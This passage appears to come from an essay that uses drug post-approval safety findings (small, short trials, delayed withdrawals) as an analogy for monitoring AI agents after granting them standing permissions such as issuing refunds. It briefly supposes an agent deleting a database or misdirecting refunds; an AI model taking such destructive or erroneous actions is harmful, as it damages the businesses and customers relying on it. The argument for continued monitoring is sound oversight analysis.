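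One reason is that the main trials are small and short. According to The Hospitalist, most enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about an 18% chance of including at least one case. A side effect that takes two years to develop wouldn't appear in a six-month trial.

Only three of the 123 safety actions were withdrawals, while the others were warnings and announcements. Most of the drugs stayed on the market, and approving them may well have been the right decision, so the 32% is not a miss rate for the approval process. Accelerated approval allows earlier access on less complete evidence, and safety actions were about twice as common for drugs approved this way as for other drugs. But they were less than half as common for drugs that the regulator reviewed in under 200 days, so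 speed alone doesn't explain the problems. Perhaps the quickest reviews were of the most straightforward drugs.

The more recent *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, with a median delay of 2.2 years. This share is higher partly because the study also counted less serious warnings. When the regulator had required follow-up studies that included safety analyses, 12 of 13 drugs had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The regulator may have required these studies for riskier drugs, but people probably also found more harm because they looked for it. Similarly, when a company starts monitoring its agents properly, recorded harm could rise even though the agents are no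 worse than before.

Detection doesn't always lead to a quick response. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers only withdrawn drugs, found that for those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of a harmful reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal.

The comparison with agents has limits. Many patients take the same drug, so rare harms eventually show up in the statistics, whereas an agent may delete a given database only once. Withdrawing a drug also protects future patients without undoing the harm to earlier ones. Approving a drug is therefore more like giving an agent standing permission to do something, such as issue refunds, than like approving a single call. If one refund in 5,000 goes to the wrong person, a test with 1,000 refunds will probably show no errors, and the company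 will then find the fault only if it keeps checking refunds after granting the permission.
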